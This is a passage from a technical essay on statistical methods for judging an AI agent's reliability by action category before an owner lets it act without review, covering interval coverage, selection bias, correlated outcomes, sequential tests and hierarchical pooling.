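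Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, with twelve fixed pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98 and 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table shows the coverage of four intervals that should all reach 95%. The last column gives the lowest coverage for any single combination.

| Interval | 15 outcomes | 30 outcomes | 50 outcomes | 100 outcomes | Lowest |
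|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

The figure can be as low as 16.6% because an agent with a true reliability of 0.98 has an 82% chance of a perfect record on ten tasks. Several pass rates in this test are close to 0 or 1, which pulls down the averages for the two poor methods. But pass rates close to 1 are the ones that matter for permissions, since nobody plans to hand over a category to an agent that often fails in it.

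Bayesian intervals can also contain a particular θ less often than their stated level, even if their coverage is right on average. Coverage for one interval that Arawjo tested dropped to 81% in the worst case. A uniform prior can produce this result when θ is 0.98 and there are ten outcomes. A single failure brings the top of the interval just below 0.98, so the interval misses θ whenever the agent fails at least once, which happens 18% of the time. These misses understate the agent's reliability. The lower bound, which an owner would use to grant permission, stays below 0.98 in every case.

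### Picking the records that look best

Suppose an owner tries an agent five times in each of 20 categories of action, and the agent's true reliability is 0.85 in all of them. The chance of five successes in five attempts is 0.85⁵, or 0.44, so about nine categories will have a perfect record. If the owner hands those nine over to the agent, it will fail at them 15% of the time, the same rate as in the other eleven. After five more attempts in each category, only about four of the nine would have a perfect record again.

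Using the same outcomes to pick the categories and to judge them is a mistake. Later outcomes played no part in the choice, so an owner can check the nine categories by reviewing a few more actions in each before letting the agent act alone.

A prior can correct for selecting categories with perfect records if it matches how reliability varies between categories. The selected categories then have an average reliability equal to their posterior mean, whatever rule the owner used to pick them. After five successes, the posterior mean under a uniform prior is 6/7, or 0.86, which is close to the true 0.85. But if the agent's true reliability were 0.60 in every category, one or two of the 20 categories would still have a perfect record, and their posterior mean would also be 0.86. The system has to pool the records of many categories to find out how reliability varies.

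Using the lower bound doesn't remove the problem either, because its 95% applies to one category at a time. If 20 categories all had a true reliability of 0.90 and 28 outcomes each, about one of them would have a perfect record by luck, and its lower bound would be just above 0.90. For evaluations that make many comparisons at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which widens the intervals so that all of them contain their true values at once 95% of the time. For 20 lower bounds, the correction would raise the level of each from 95% to 99.74%, and the bound after five successes would fall from 0.61 to 0.37.

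An owner will also overestimate an agent's success rate, on average, if they stop collecting outcomes as soon as the record looks good. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove this in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*. In their simplest example, someone records outcomes until the first success. If the true success probability is 0.5, the recorded success rate averages 69%.

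A promotion rule can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's true reliability is 85% and the owner requires an observed success rate of at least 90%. If the owner checks once, after 20 actions, the agent passes 40% of the time. If the owner checks after every action from the fifth to the twentieth and promotes the agent the first time it meets the standard, it passes 66% of the time, and its observed success rate at promotion averages 97%.

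Thompson sampling pushes observed rates the other way. An option with early bad luck gets fewer attempts, so the bad luck stays in its record, while an option with early good luck gets more attempts, which bring its rate back down. Shin and colleagues give a formula that covers both effects for any given option:

bias of the observed rate = −Cov(observed rate, number of attempts) / expected number of attempts

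Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive when higher observed rates tend to come with more attempts. Suppose a firm gives a new agent one task, and a second only if it succeeds at the first. If the agent's true success probability is 0.5, its average observed rate is 0.375. If an owner instead stops testing as soon as the record looks good, higher observed rates tend to come with fewer attempts, so the covariance is negative and the bias is upward.

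The net bias can therefore go either way when a bandit algorithm collects the data and someone then picks the best option. The office agent's case is simpler. If a person reviews every proposed action, the number of outcomes in a category doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing, so no downward bias offsets the upward bias from picking lucky categories or moments.

### Outcomes that succeed or fail together

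The Beta update treats outcomes as independent, but outcomes from the same session often share a cause. If an agent misreads an instruction and writes ten chat replies based on that misreading, the ten failures provide little more evidence than one would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike outcomes from the same session are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than outcomes from different sessions, and 1 when each session is all success or all failure. In sessions of m actions, each outcome is correlated with m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by a factor called the design effect:

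design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of outcomes / design effect

For 50 actions in five sessions of ten, with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is 50 / 3.7, or about 14. If the office agent's chat replies came from five such sessions, scaling down its successes and failures to match would lower the bound from 0.83 to about 0.70. Longer sessions would add little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of sessions divided by ρ, which is about 17 here.

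How the failures are spread across sessions gives some indication of the correlation. The standard estimate of ρ would be 0.33 if all four bad chat replies came from one session, but slightly below zero, with no sign of a link, if they came from four different sessions. Five sessions are too few to estimate ρ accurately, but a system that stores only two numbers for each category can't estimate it at all, because those numbers don't record which session each outcome came from.

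*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between repeated attempts at the same question, usually with 64 attempts per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, where agents answer questions using tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where they combine information from several documents. If an owner tested an agent by running five requests ten times each, correlations in this range would mean that the 50 outcomes carried as much information as 6 to 13 independent ones. Different requests in one session are probably less alike than repeats of one request, so these figures don't directly give a value for office work.

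The researchers regard a high correlation as a good sign because it means an agent behaves consistently on each question. But a high correlation also makes repeats less useful for estimating overall reliability. The paper includes a standard-error formula that treats all attempts as independent. With 64 attempts per question and a correlation of 0.77, the true standard error would be about seven times as large as the formula gives. In a separate analysis of how to spend a fixed testing budget, the researchers do account for the correlation, and they recommend more tasks with fewer repeats. In their example, where success varies five times as much between tasks as between repeats, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each.

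Switching to a Beta posterior does not solve this problem. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, intervals from the ordinary Beta posterior contained the true value less often than their stated level. So did Wilson intervals and intervals from a normal approximation corrected for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success probability had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The group probabilities vary around an overall θ, and a parameter d controls how closely they cluster around it. The correlation between outcomes in the same group is 1 / (d + 1).

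To fit the model, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs of values for θ and d from the prior and weighted each pair by how well it predicted the number of successes in each group. They then computed the interval from the weighted values of θ. The simulated data came from the same kind of model, which favoured this method, but the simulation still shows that the ordinary Beta posterior is overconfident when outcomes are related.

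### When the prior improves the estimate

A prior does not always make the estimate more accurate, even with independent outcomes and no picking. Under the condition from Wu and colleagues given earlier, the posterior mean is more accurate only when θ is neither very high nor very low. The proof compares the expected squared errors of the two estimates for a fixed θ.

Write v for θ(1 − θ), the variance of one outcome. The raw rate is correct on average, so its expected squared error is just its variance:

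error of the raw rate = v / n

The posterior mean after s successes is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Its variance is n × v / (n + 2)², which is smaller, but its average differs from θ by (1 − 2θ) / (n + 2). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

error of the posterior mean = [n × v + (1 − 2θ)²] / (n + 2)²

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4v, the posterior mean has the smaller or equal error when

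n × [1 + (n − 4) × v] ≤ (n + 2)² × v

Collecting the terms in v gives v ≥ n / (8n + 4). For eight outcomes, this holds when θ is between 0.14 and 0.86. The next table shows the square root of each expected squared error after eight outcomes. This is roughly the size of a typical error.

| True θ | Raw rate: typical error | Posterior mean: typical error | Posterior mean: average value |
|---|---|---|---|
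| 0.70 | 0.162 | 0.136 | 0.66 |
| 0.85 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.89 |

The posterior mean is less accurate for the two most reliable agents, but its errors there are all underestimates. The highest posterior mean that eight outcomes can give is 0.90, from eight successes, so it never overrates an agent whose true reliability is above 0.90. The uniform prior pulls every estimate towards one half, so it overrates poor agents. An agent with a true reliability of 0.20 would have an average posterior mean of 0.26, which is still far too low for it to be given any permissions.

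Wu and colleagues also show that once the outcomes are known, the posterior mean always has the smaller expected squared error. This is true by definition because the expectation is over the posterior itself, so it gives someone who doubts the prior no reason to prefer the Bayesian estimate.

### Bayesian-Agent's rules and results

*Bayesian-Agent* applies these estimates to an agent's reusable instructions, or "skills". After each task, the system updates its estimate for the skill and applies the first of these rules that fits:

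1. With no outcomes yet, explore, which means keep trying the skill.
2. After at least three failures, if the estimated success probability is below 0.45, retire the skill.
3. If the same kind of failure has occurred at least twice, patch the instructions.
4. If at least four outcomes come from three or more contexts, split the skill.
5. After at least three outcomes, if the estimated success probability is at least 0.72, compress the instructions.
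6. Otherwise, explore.

The estimate in rules 2 and 5 is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. Three successes in a row raise it to 0.80, which is enough to satisfy rule 5, although the lower bound is only 0.47. A skill that succeeds 70% of the time has a 16% chance of failing three times before its third success, which would trigger rule 2. The prior prevents an extreme decision after one or two outcomes, but the rules do not depend on how uncertain the estimate still is. This matters less for instructions, which a developer can restore, than it would for permission to issue refunds.

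In the comparison on 40 financial-reasoning tasks described earlier, the Bayesian version solved 28 tasks with each of the two models on the researchers' own software, and the raw-rate version solved 15 and 18. The same software with its skills left unchanged solved 25 and 26. The Bayesian version's gains of three and two tasks over this baseline could easily be chance in single runs of 40 tasks. Most of the gap between the two versions arose because the raw-rate version did much worse than the baseline.

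Token counts support the same conclusion. The Bayesian runs and the runs without skill changes each used about 10 million tokens, while the raw-rate runs used about 4 million. The raw-rate version often stopped without creating the required file or crashed on blank rows in the price data. The Bayesian runs kept instructions in the prompt that warned against these mistakes. The other framework solved 18 and 24 tasks without skill changes, so the Bayesian version gained three and two tasks there as well. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior.

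The researchers repeated the comparison on one of the models, with the tasks in a different order. The Bayesian version solved 27 of the 40 tasks instead of 28, and the raw-rate version solved 15 again. A Beta posterior doesn't depend on the order of outcomes, but the order can matter here because early outcomes change the instructions for later tasks. Those changes also mean that the success probability doesn't stay fixed, although the squared-error comparison assumes it does.

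The largest gains in the paper come from a different procedure, which reruns only the tasks the agent failed the first time. On the financial tasks, one model went from 18 solved to 26. This score can't go down, because the procedure keeps every earlier success, including the lucky ones. If the agent had a 45% chance of solving each task, it would solve about ten of the 22 failures on a second attempt with no new instructions. Some tasks are harder than others, so an ordinary retry would probably solve fewer than ten. The paper's method solved eight, but the paper doesn't report an ordinary retry for comparison.

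## How many observations are enough

A minimum sample threshold stops a system from acting on too few outcomes. Bayesian-Agent's rules, for example, can trigger after only three. The right threshold depends on the reliability the owner wants to show, how many failures occur and how often the owner checks. An agent needs 59 successes without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its reliability is above 0.95. Developers have published defaults as low as 3 and 10, though they chose them for a different purpose.

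### Records with no failures, or a few

An agent whose true reliability is exactly 0.95 succeeds n times in a row with probability 0.95^n. Once n is large enough to bring this down to 5%, a perfect record is good evidence that the agent is better than 0.95. Setting target^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(target)

which the owner rounds up. For a target of 0.95, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 successes.

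If the record contains one failure, the owner needs to know the probability that an agent whose success rate equals the target would fail at most once in n attempts. That probability is target^n + n × target^(n−1) × (1 − target). The table gives the smallest n, counting failed attempts, for which it is 5% or less.

| Target | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
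| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts are classical and use no prior. They match the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval that Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice and describe as equivalent to the Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. Adding the uniform prior lowers every count in the table by one. After n successes and no failures, the posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1), and θ lies below 0.95 with probability 0.95^(n+1), so 58 successes are enough to bring that probability below 0.05.

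Other priors change the required number of observations much more. The lower bound rises above 0.95 after 38 straight successes with the Jeffreys prior, but only after 149 with the sceptical prior Beta(1, 4). A threshold therefore means little unless the owner also states the prior.

Under the uniform prior, the office agent needs 20 more successful emails in a row to bring its lower bound to 0.90. Chat replies, which already include four failures, need 38 more successes in a row, and refunds need 42. These figures assume independent outcomes. If outcomes are linked, the figures apply to the effective sample size.

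After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when the failure probability x is small, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. Thirty clean attempts rule out a failure rate above roughly 10%, and 300 rule out one above roughly 1%. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts. The rule overstates the limit for very short records. For eight emails it gives 37.5%, while the exact classical limit is 31%. With one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

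An agent has to be well above the target to have a good chance of passing such a test. An agent with a true reliability of 0.97 exceeds the 0.95 target but has only a 17% chance of 59 straight successes. With a reliability of 0.99, the chance is 55%. A good agent is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures. The 0.99 agent has a 76% chance of at most one failure in 93 attempts and an 87% chance of at most two in 124. The owner must choose one of these tests in advance, because trying the next test whenever the agent fails one gives a poor agent several chances to pass.

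The closer an agent's true reliability is to the target, the more attempts the test needs. For an agent with a true reliability of 0.95, a test needs about 180 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that its reliability is above 0.90.

### Sample size for an interval of a given width

Some owners want to know the reliability itself, for instance to estimate how many chat replies will need correcting each week. They can choose the precision they need and work backwards from the normal approximation. For an expected success rate p and a margin of w on either side,

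n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

A margin of error of 0.05 requires 73 outcomes if p is 0.95, 139 if p is 0.90, and 385 if p is 0.50. Halving the margin requires four times as many outcomes.

Like the normal approximation, the formula is less accurate when the success rate is near 100%. A condition from Bowyer and colleagues implies that the normal interval around a raw success rate of 95% extends above 100% when there are fewer than 73 outcomes. The Wilson interval needs 83 outcomes to reach a half-width of 0.05, rather than the 73 that the formula gives. The formula is still good enough for planning, as long as the owner calculates the final interval by a better method.

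### The default of ten in vLLM Semantic Router

vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that sends each request to one of several language models. vLLM Semantic Router's *Thompson Sampling Selection* describes a selector that keeps a Beta posterior for each model, and optionally for each user. One of its settings, min_samples, has a default of 10 and the description "Minimum samples before full exploitation". Exploitation here means choosing the model that looks best. The documentation warns that too low a value leads to exploiting too early.

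Ten outcomes are far too few to certify an agent. Ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of only 0.76 under the uniform prior, and an agent with a true reliability of 0.85 has a 20% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The developers do not claim that ten outcomes are enough for certification. If the router settles on the wrong model too soon, users get somewhat worse answers until feedback corrects it. A firm that used the same threshold to decide when an agent may issue refunds would risk much more serious mistakes.

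It is also unclear what min_samples did in the running software. The documentation includes Go functions for choosing a model and recording feedback, but neither uses min_samples. The selection function applies Thompson sampling whether a model has ten outcomes or none. The code also doesn't use the setting for discounting old outcomes, so it may be a simplified version of the real program.

The project has since changed how users configure this part of the router. vLLM Semantic Router's *Model Selection Overview*, for version 0.2, lists Thompson sampling as one of nine selection algorithms. The project's *RL Driven* document, which is undated, describes it as the default mode of a broader algorithm. That document mentions min_samples only in a remark that Thompson sampling needs enough samples to exploit effectively, and omits it from the table of parameters.

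On 15 July 2026, the developers audited the main development branch. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026), the public setting is now a strategy called routing_sampling, and the software rejects the old bandit settings. vLLM Semantic Router's *Harden the Router Learning runtime contract* (2026) lists "RL-driven" among historical names. Neither mentions min_samples, but it appears to have been removed along with the settings that contained it. vLLM Semantic Router's *config* (2026), a bug report from three days before the audit, names a source file called rl_driven.go, so some of the old code was still there at that point.

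The audit doesn't show what the released version accepts. Version 0.3, the latest major release covered in vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026), came out in June, before the audit. vLLM promoted a session_aware selection algorithm when announcing it, but the roadmap lists the interface of that name among those the development branch rejects. The default of ten is therefore best treated as a documented setting from an earlier design, and there is no published evidence of how well it worked.

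### Warm-up counts

Other routers use even smaller numbers. OpenJarvis' *bandit_router* documents a model selector whose min_pulls setting defaults to 3, with a code comment that reads "minimum pulls before trusting estimates". The selector tracks each model's performance separately for each class of query. Until every model has at least three outcomes for a class, it picks at random among the models that have fewer. After that, it uses Thompson sampling or an upper-confidence-bound rule.

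The code only ensures that each model gets a few tries, although the comment suggests a test of reliability. A model that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding on all three of three tries, and its lower bound would then be 0.47. This does little harm in a router, because both selection rules keep exploring and later failures will lower the model's estimated reliability.

*Ballad* also sets a warm-up threshold of 3 and enforces it by giving any model with a lower count an infinite score. Each call produces four candidate programs and adds four to the model's count, so one call completes the warm-up. A full run is limited to 1,000 calls.

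Ballad can use such a short warm-up because its score includes a bonus for models it has tried less, so a model that starts badly can still get another chance. The bonus is √(ln 1,000 / n) for a model with a count of n, which is 1.31 after the first four programs and 0.26 after 100. The score is designed to find the model most likely to produce an exceptional program, not one that succeeds consistently, so even a long run would not show that a model is reliable in the sense an owner needs.

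### Using a count in place of a lower bound

A count measures how much evidence there is, but not whether it is favourable. After ten outcomes, the lower bound is 0.76 with no failures, 0.64 with one, 0.53 with two and 0.27 with five, yet all four records meet a threshold of ten.

Adding a minimum success rate helps, but not enough. If an owner requires at least 30 outcomes and a success rate of at least 90%, a record of 27 successes in 30 meets both conditions, yet its lower bound is 0.77. The lower bound combines the size of the record and the success rate in one figure, so an owner who can calculate it has little need for a count as a measure of uncertainty.

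A count is still useful as a second condition. Anyone can check it without statistical software, and it guards against a bad prior. Suppose a confident developer starts a new agent at Beta(19, 1), which has a mean of 0.95. The lower bound is then 0.85 before the agent has done anything, so an owner who required 0.85 would hand over the category immediately. A minimum of ten real outcomes would prevent this, and if two of the ten were failures, the lower bound would fall to 0.80. The count must leave out the prior's imaginary outcomes, or the agent would start with a count of 20 and pass before doing anything.

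Ten observations may be a reasonable minimum for this purpose, since the owner then has to look at some real outcomes before relying on the prior. Which fixed rule the system follows until it reaches that minimum is a separate choice.

### Checking after every action

The numbers in the first table apply only if the owner checks once, after a preset number of attempts. If the owner checks after every outcome, those numbers are too low because a mediocre agent gets many chances to pass, as with the promotion rule described earlier.

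Consider a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten successes in a row, with a counter that goes back to zero at each failure. An agent with a true reliability of 0.85 has a 20% chance of passing on its first ten actions, but over 100 actions it is almost certain to pass at some point. The exact probability comes from a short recurrence. Let a(n) be the probability that the first n actions contain no run of ten successes. This is 1 for n below 10, and a(10) = 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.803. For the first run to finish at a later action n, the agent must fail at action n − 10, succeed at the next ten, and have had no run before the failure. So

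a(n) = a(n − 1) − 0.15 × 0.85¹⁰ × a(n − 11)

The calculation gives a(100) = 0.0095, so the agent has a 99.1% chance of producing a run of ten within 100 actions. The chance is already above 50% within 21 actions, and the average wait is 27 actions. An agent that fails three times in ten still has a 58% chance of passing within 100 actions.

The lower bound has the same problem, though less severely. Suppose the owner recalculates it after every outcome, under a uniform prior, and promotes the agent as soon as the bound reaches 0.85. The agent can pass with 18 successes and no failures, with one failure in 29 attempts, with two in 39, and so on. An agent whose true reliability is exactly 0.85 will pass within 100 outcomes about 16% of the time. A single check at a point fixed in advance would pass it no more than about 5% of the time. With unlimited outcomes, the repeated check would be certain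 to pass it.

The posterior doesn't depend on when the owner looks. If agents' reliabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, at least 95% of the agents that passed would have a reliability above 0.85, however often the owner checked. The 16% applies to an agent whose reliability is exactly 0.85. But the 95% figure depends on the prior matching the agents a firm actually has. If most of them are slightly below 0.85, most of the promotions will be mistakes. An owner who doesn't trust the prior needs a test that holds for every value of θ.

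### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War so that inspectors could check results as they arrived. The owner names two reliabilities in advance, one too low to accept and one that would be good enough. Here these are 0.85 and 0.95. After each outcome, the system calculates how much more probable the record is if θ is 0.95 than if θ is 0.85:

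likelihood ratio = (0.95 / 0.85)^s × (0.05 / 0.15)^f

where s and f are the successes and failures so far. Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.12 and each failure divides it by 3. The owner promotes the agent when the ratio reaches 20, turns it down when the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise keeps collecting outcomes.

The boundary of 20 limits the chance of a mistaken promotion to 5%, however often the owner looks. If the true reliability is 0.85, the expected multiplier at each step is 0.85 × (0.95 / 0.85) + 0.15 × (0.05 / 0.15) = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, because with a higher chance, a plan to stop at £20 would yield more than £1 on average. The limit holds for any reliability below 0.85 too. By the same argument, an agent with a reliability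 of 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of being turned down.

Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into counts. The owner promotes the agent when

s ≥ 26.9 + 9.9 × f

and turns it down when s ≤ 9.9 × f − 26.9. This gives the following plan:

| Failures so far | Promote at this many successes | Turn down at this many successes or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | – |
| 1 | 37 | – |
| 2 | 47 | – |
| 3 | 57 | 2 |
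| 4 | 67 | 12 |

Ruling out a reliability of 0.85 takes 27 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about ten more. A single check planned in advance would take 19 successes without a failure, so checking after every outcome requires eight more. Ten successes in a row bring the ratio to only 3.04. The office agent's eight emails bring it to 2.4, and its chat replies, with 46 successes and four failures, bring it to 2.1, so the owner would keep reviewing both.

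The sequential test often needs fewer outcomes than a fixed sample. A fixed test needs 93 outcomes to keep both kinds of error to 5%, and it promotes the agent if no more than eight of them are failures. The sequential test averages about 53 outcomes if θ is 0.95 and 38 if θ is 0.85, according to Wald's approximate formulas. The true averages are somewhat higher because the formulas ignore how far the ratio jumps past a boundary. The saving is smaller for agents between the two values. At a reliability of about 0.91, the test averages 73 outcomes by the same formulas and has a roughly even chance of promoting the agent.

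A promotion under this plan shows only that the agent's reliability is above 0.85. To show that it's above 0.95, the owner could test 0.95 against 0.99, which takes 73 successes if there are no failures, and 39 more for each failure.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a decision between two values but no running estimate. A confidence sequence provides one as a series of intervals, one after each outcome, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true θ. For ordinary 95% intervals, that probability applies only to each sample size separately.

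One way to build such a sequence is to extend the likelihood ratio. The owner averages the probability of the record over every reliability from 0 to 1, using the uniform prior, instead of naming a good reliability such as 0.95. For each candidate value of θ, the system divides this average by the probability of the record under that candidate and drops the candidate if the ratio reaches 20. The argument about the gambler still applies, so the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being dropped.

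For a perfect record of n successes, the average of θ^n is 1 / (n + 1), so the lower end of the interval is the value of θ that solves

(n + 1) × θ^n = 0.05

After ten successes, this is 0.58, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary lower bound. The number of straight successes needed to pass 0.90 rises from 29 to 69. For 0.95 it rises from 59 to 158, and for 0.99 from 299 to 984. Applied to the office agent's record, the sequence gives these lower limits:

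| Action category | Ordinary lower bound | Lower end of the confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar edits, 190 of 200 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Chat replies, 46 of 50 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| External emails, 8 of 8 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Refunds, 2 of 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Part of the difference arises because the sequence also guards against setting the upper end too low, which doesn't matter to an owner granting permission. The rest comes from letting the owner check at any time without choosing a standard beforehand. Under the sequence, calendar edits would no longer meet a standard of 0.90. If the owner can name the two reliabilities in advance, Wald's test needs 73 straight successes to pass 0.95, instead of 158. An owner who can wait for a fixed number of outcomes and look only once can still use the figure of 59.

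All of these methods assume that θ stays constant throughout the test. If a developer replaces the agent's model after 40 of the 59 outcomes, only the last 19 are certain to describe the new agent.

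## Drawing categories and sharing evidence between them

Under a uniform prior, each category needs 58 straight successes to bring its lower bound above 0.95 and be released, so four categories need at least 232 reviewed actions and twenty need at least 1,160. Broad categories collect enough actions sooner, but they mix easy actions with hard ones. Splitting them makes each category more uniform but leaves many with very few actions.

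### How finely to divide

Researchers who build benchmarks face the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, a set of about 300 very hard mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems each. For the Strategos library, lvlup-sw recommends at least 100 tasks per category, or at least 700 for the seven default categories, and advises merging similar categories when data are sparse.

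A short calculation shows when a division is worthwhile. Suppose two kinds of email have true reliabilities that differ by Δ, and the owner has n outcomes of each. The raw rate of a joint record misses each reliability by Δ/2, however long the record grows. Separate records avoid this bias but have twice the sampling variance. If v is the variance of one outcome, separate records have the smaller expected squared error when

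n > 2v / Δ²

For reliabilities near 0.90, v is about 0.09. If the two kinds differ by 20 percentage points, separate records are better from about five outcomes of each kind. A difference of 10 points takes 18 outcomes of each kind, and a difference of 5 points takes 72. An owner should therefore divide a category early if they have good reason to expect a large difference, such as between replies to regular clients and first messages to strangers, and keep the kinds together if the difference is likely to be small.

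### When the mix of tasks changes

A mixed category's success rate correctly predicts how often the agent will succeed as long as new actions come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the mix changes, the prediction can be wrong. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at one task 20% of the time and at another 80% of the time. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Reversing the proportions raises it to 0.65, although the agent is the same.

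The office agent's calendar edits could be such a mixture. Suppose it gets 98% of simple edits right but only 80% of edits to recurring meetings, and simple edits are five times as common. Its reliability across the category is 0.95. If a reorganisation means that half of all edits involve recurring meetings, its reliability falls to 0.89, below the owner's standard of 0.90. The posterior mean would fall more slowly, and would still be about 0.93 after 50 more edits.

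With separate records, the owner would have seen the risk beforehand. If the original 200 edits had split in the same proportions, the agent would have about 164 successes in 167 simple edits and 26 in 33 recurring ones. The lower bound for simple edits would be 0.95, while the posterior mean for recurring ones would be 0.77. The owner could stop reviewing simple edits and keep reviewing recurring ones. To forecast next month's success rate, the owner could multiply each kind's rate by its expected share of the work and add the results.

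In *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly. Combining all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The paper's statistical model puts overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two rates. Both figures would be too high for a firm whose work was nine-tenths coding and one-tenth reasoning, for which the same rates imply about 51%.

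The mix of actions in a category may matter even more for agents. Luettgau and colleagues also ran four models about ten times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks, and found that a model usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. When this happens, a category's success rate mostly measures the share of its actions that the agent can do at all. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

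An agent's average success rate can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on five simulated business settings with about 100 tasks each. In banking support, its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops are probably noise, since the model had a limited number of attempts at each task.

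### Actions in the wrong category

Categories depend on a classifier, which assigns each action to one. Some requests match keywords for more than one of Strategos' categories. lvlup-sw's tutorial gives "Write API documentation" as an example of a writing task, but "api" is also a keyword for integration work, so the result depends on how the code resolves the conflict. A custom classifier in the same tutorial searches for keywords anywhere in the text, a method that would also find "api" in "rapid" and "capital". Requests that match no keywords go into a general category, whose success rate doesn't measure reliability at any particular kind of work.

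Such errors distort estimates most for rare categories. Suppose the office agent sends 1,000 chat replies and the classifier mislabels 1% of them as refunds. If nine of those ten replies are good, the refund record changes from two successes in three attempts to 11 in 13, with ten of the 13 outcomes coming from chat, and its posterior mean rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

Misclassifying a restricted action as a routine one hardly changes the routine category's record, but it can do more damage than the opposite error. If the classifier files a refund as a chat reply, the chat success rate barely moves, yet the refund goes out under the permission for chat. Collecting more evidence about chat replies doesn't prevent this. The system can avoid most such errors by classifying the tool call instead of the request, because the agent can issue a refund only by calling the payment tool. Where a category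 depends on content, the system can assign an ambiguous action to the most restricted category it matches. The owner can also check a random sample of assignments by hand. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

Software can also find the categories. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups test prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each group has one success probability with a uniform prior. The number of groups is also uncertain, and its prior mean is about 26 for 50 prompts, or roughly two prompts per group. Grouping by meaning works only to the extent that similar texts are equally difficult. Two emails about the same invoice may differ in difficulty if one has an attachment that should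 never leave the firm.

### A prior shared between categories

A hierarchical model offers a compromise between merging categories and keeping them apart. Bowyer and colleagues used one for questions in related groups, and it works the same way for categories. The success probability θ_c of each category c comes from a common distribution:

θ_c ~ Beta(d × m, d × (1 − m))

Here m is the group mean, the average reliability across categories, and d again measures how alike the groups are. After s successes in n attempts, the posterior mean for a category is

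(d × m + s) / (d + n) = w × m + (1 − w) × s/n, where w = d / (d + n)

The weight w sets how far the estimate moves from the category's raw success rate towards the group mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. A category with no record starts at the group mean.

Empirical Bayes is the practice of estimating m and d from the records themselves. One way starts from V, the variance of the raw rates across categories. V is larger than the true variance between categories, τ², because chance also spreads the raw rates. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources, and for categories with n outcomes each their decomposition gives

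τ² = [V − m(1 − m)/n] / (1 − 1/n)

d = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1

Suppose the firm has 20 other categories, mostly routine, with 50 outcomes each. If their raw rates average 0.90 with a variance of 0.006, then τ² is 0.0043 and d is 20. The shared prior is Beta(18, 2), which has the weight of 20 imaginary outcomes. In the next table, "partial pooling" applies this prior to the office agent, "no pooling" uses the uniform prior for each category separately, and "full pooling" treats all 261 outcomes as one record. Each cell gives the posterior mean, then the lower bound.

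| Action category | Weight on the group mean | No pooling | Partial pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar edits, 190 of 200 | 0.09 | 0.95; 0.92 | 0.95; 0.92 | 0.94; 0.91 |
| Chat replies, 46 of 50 | 0.29 | 0.90; 0.83 | 0.91; 0.85 | 0.94; 0.91 |
| External emails, 8 of 8 | 0.71 | 0.90; 0.72 | 0.93; 0.84 | 0.94; 0.91 |
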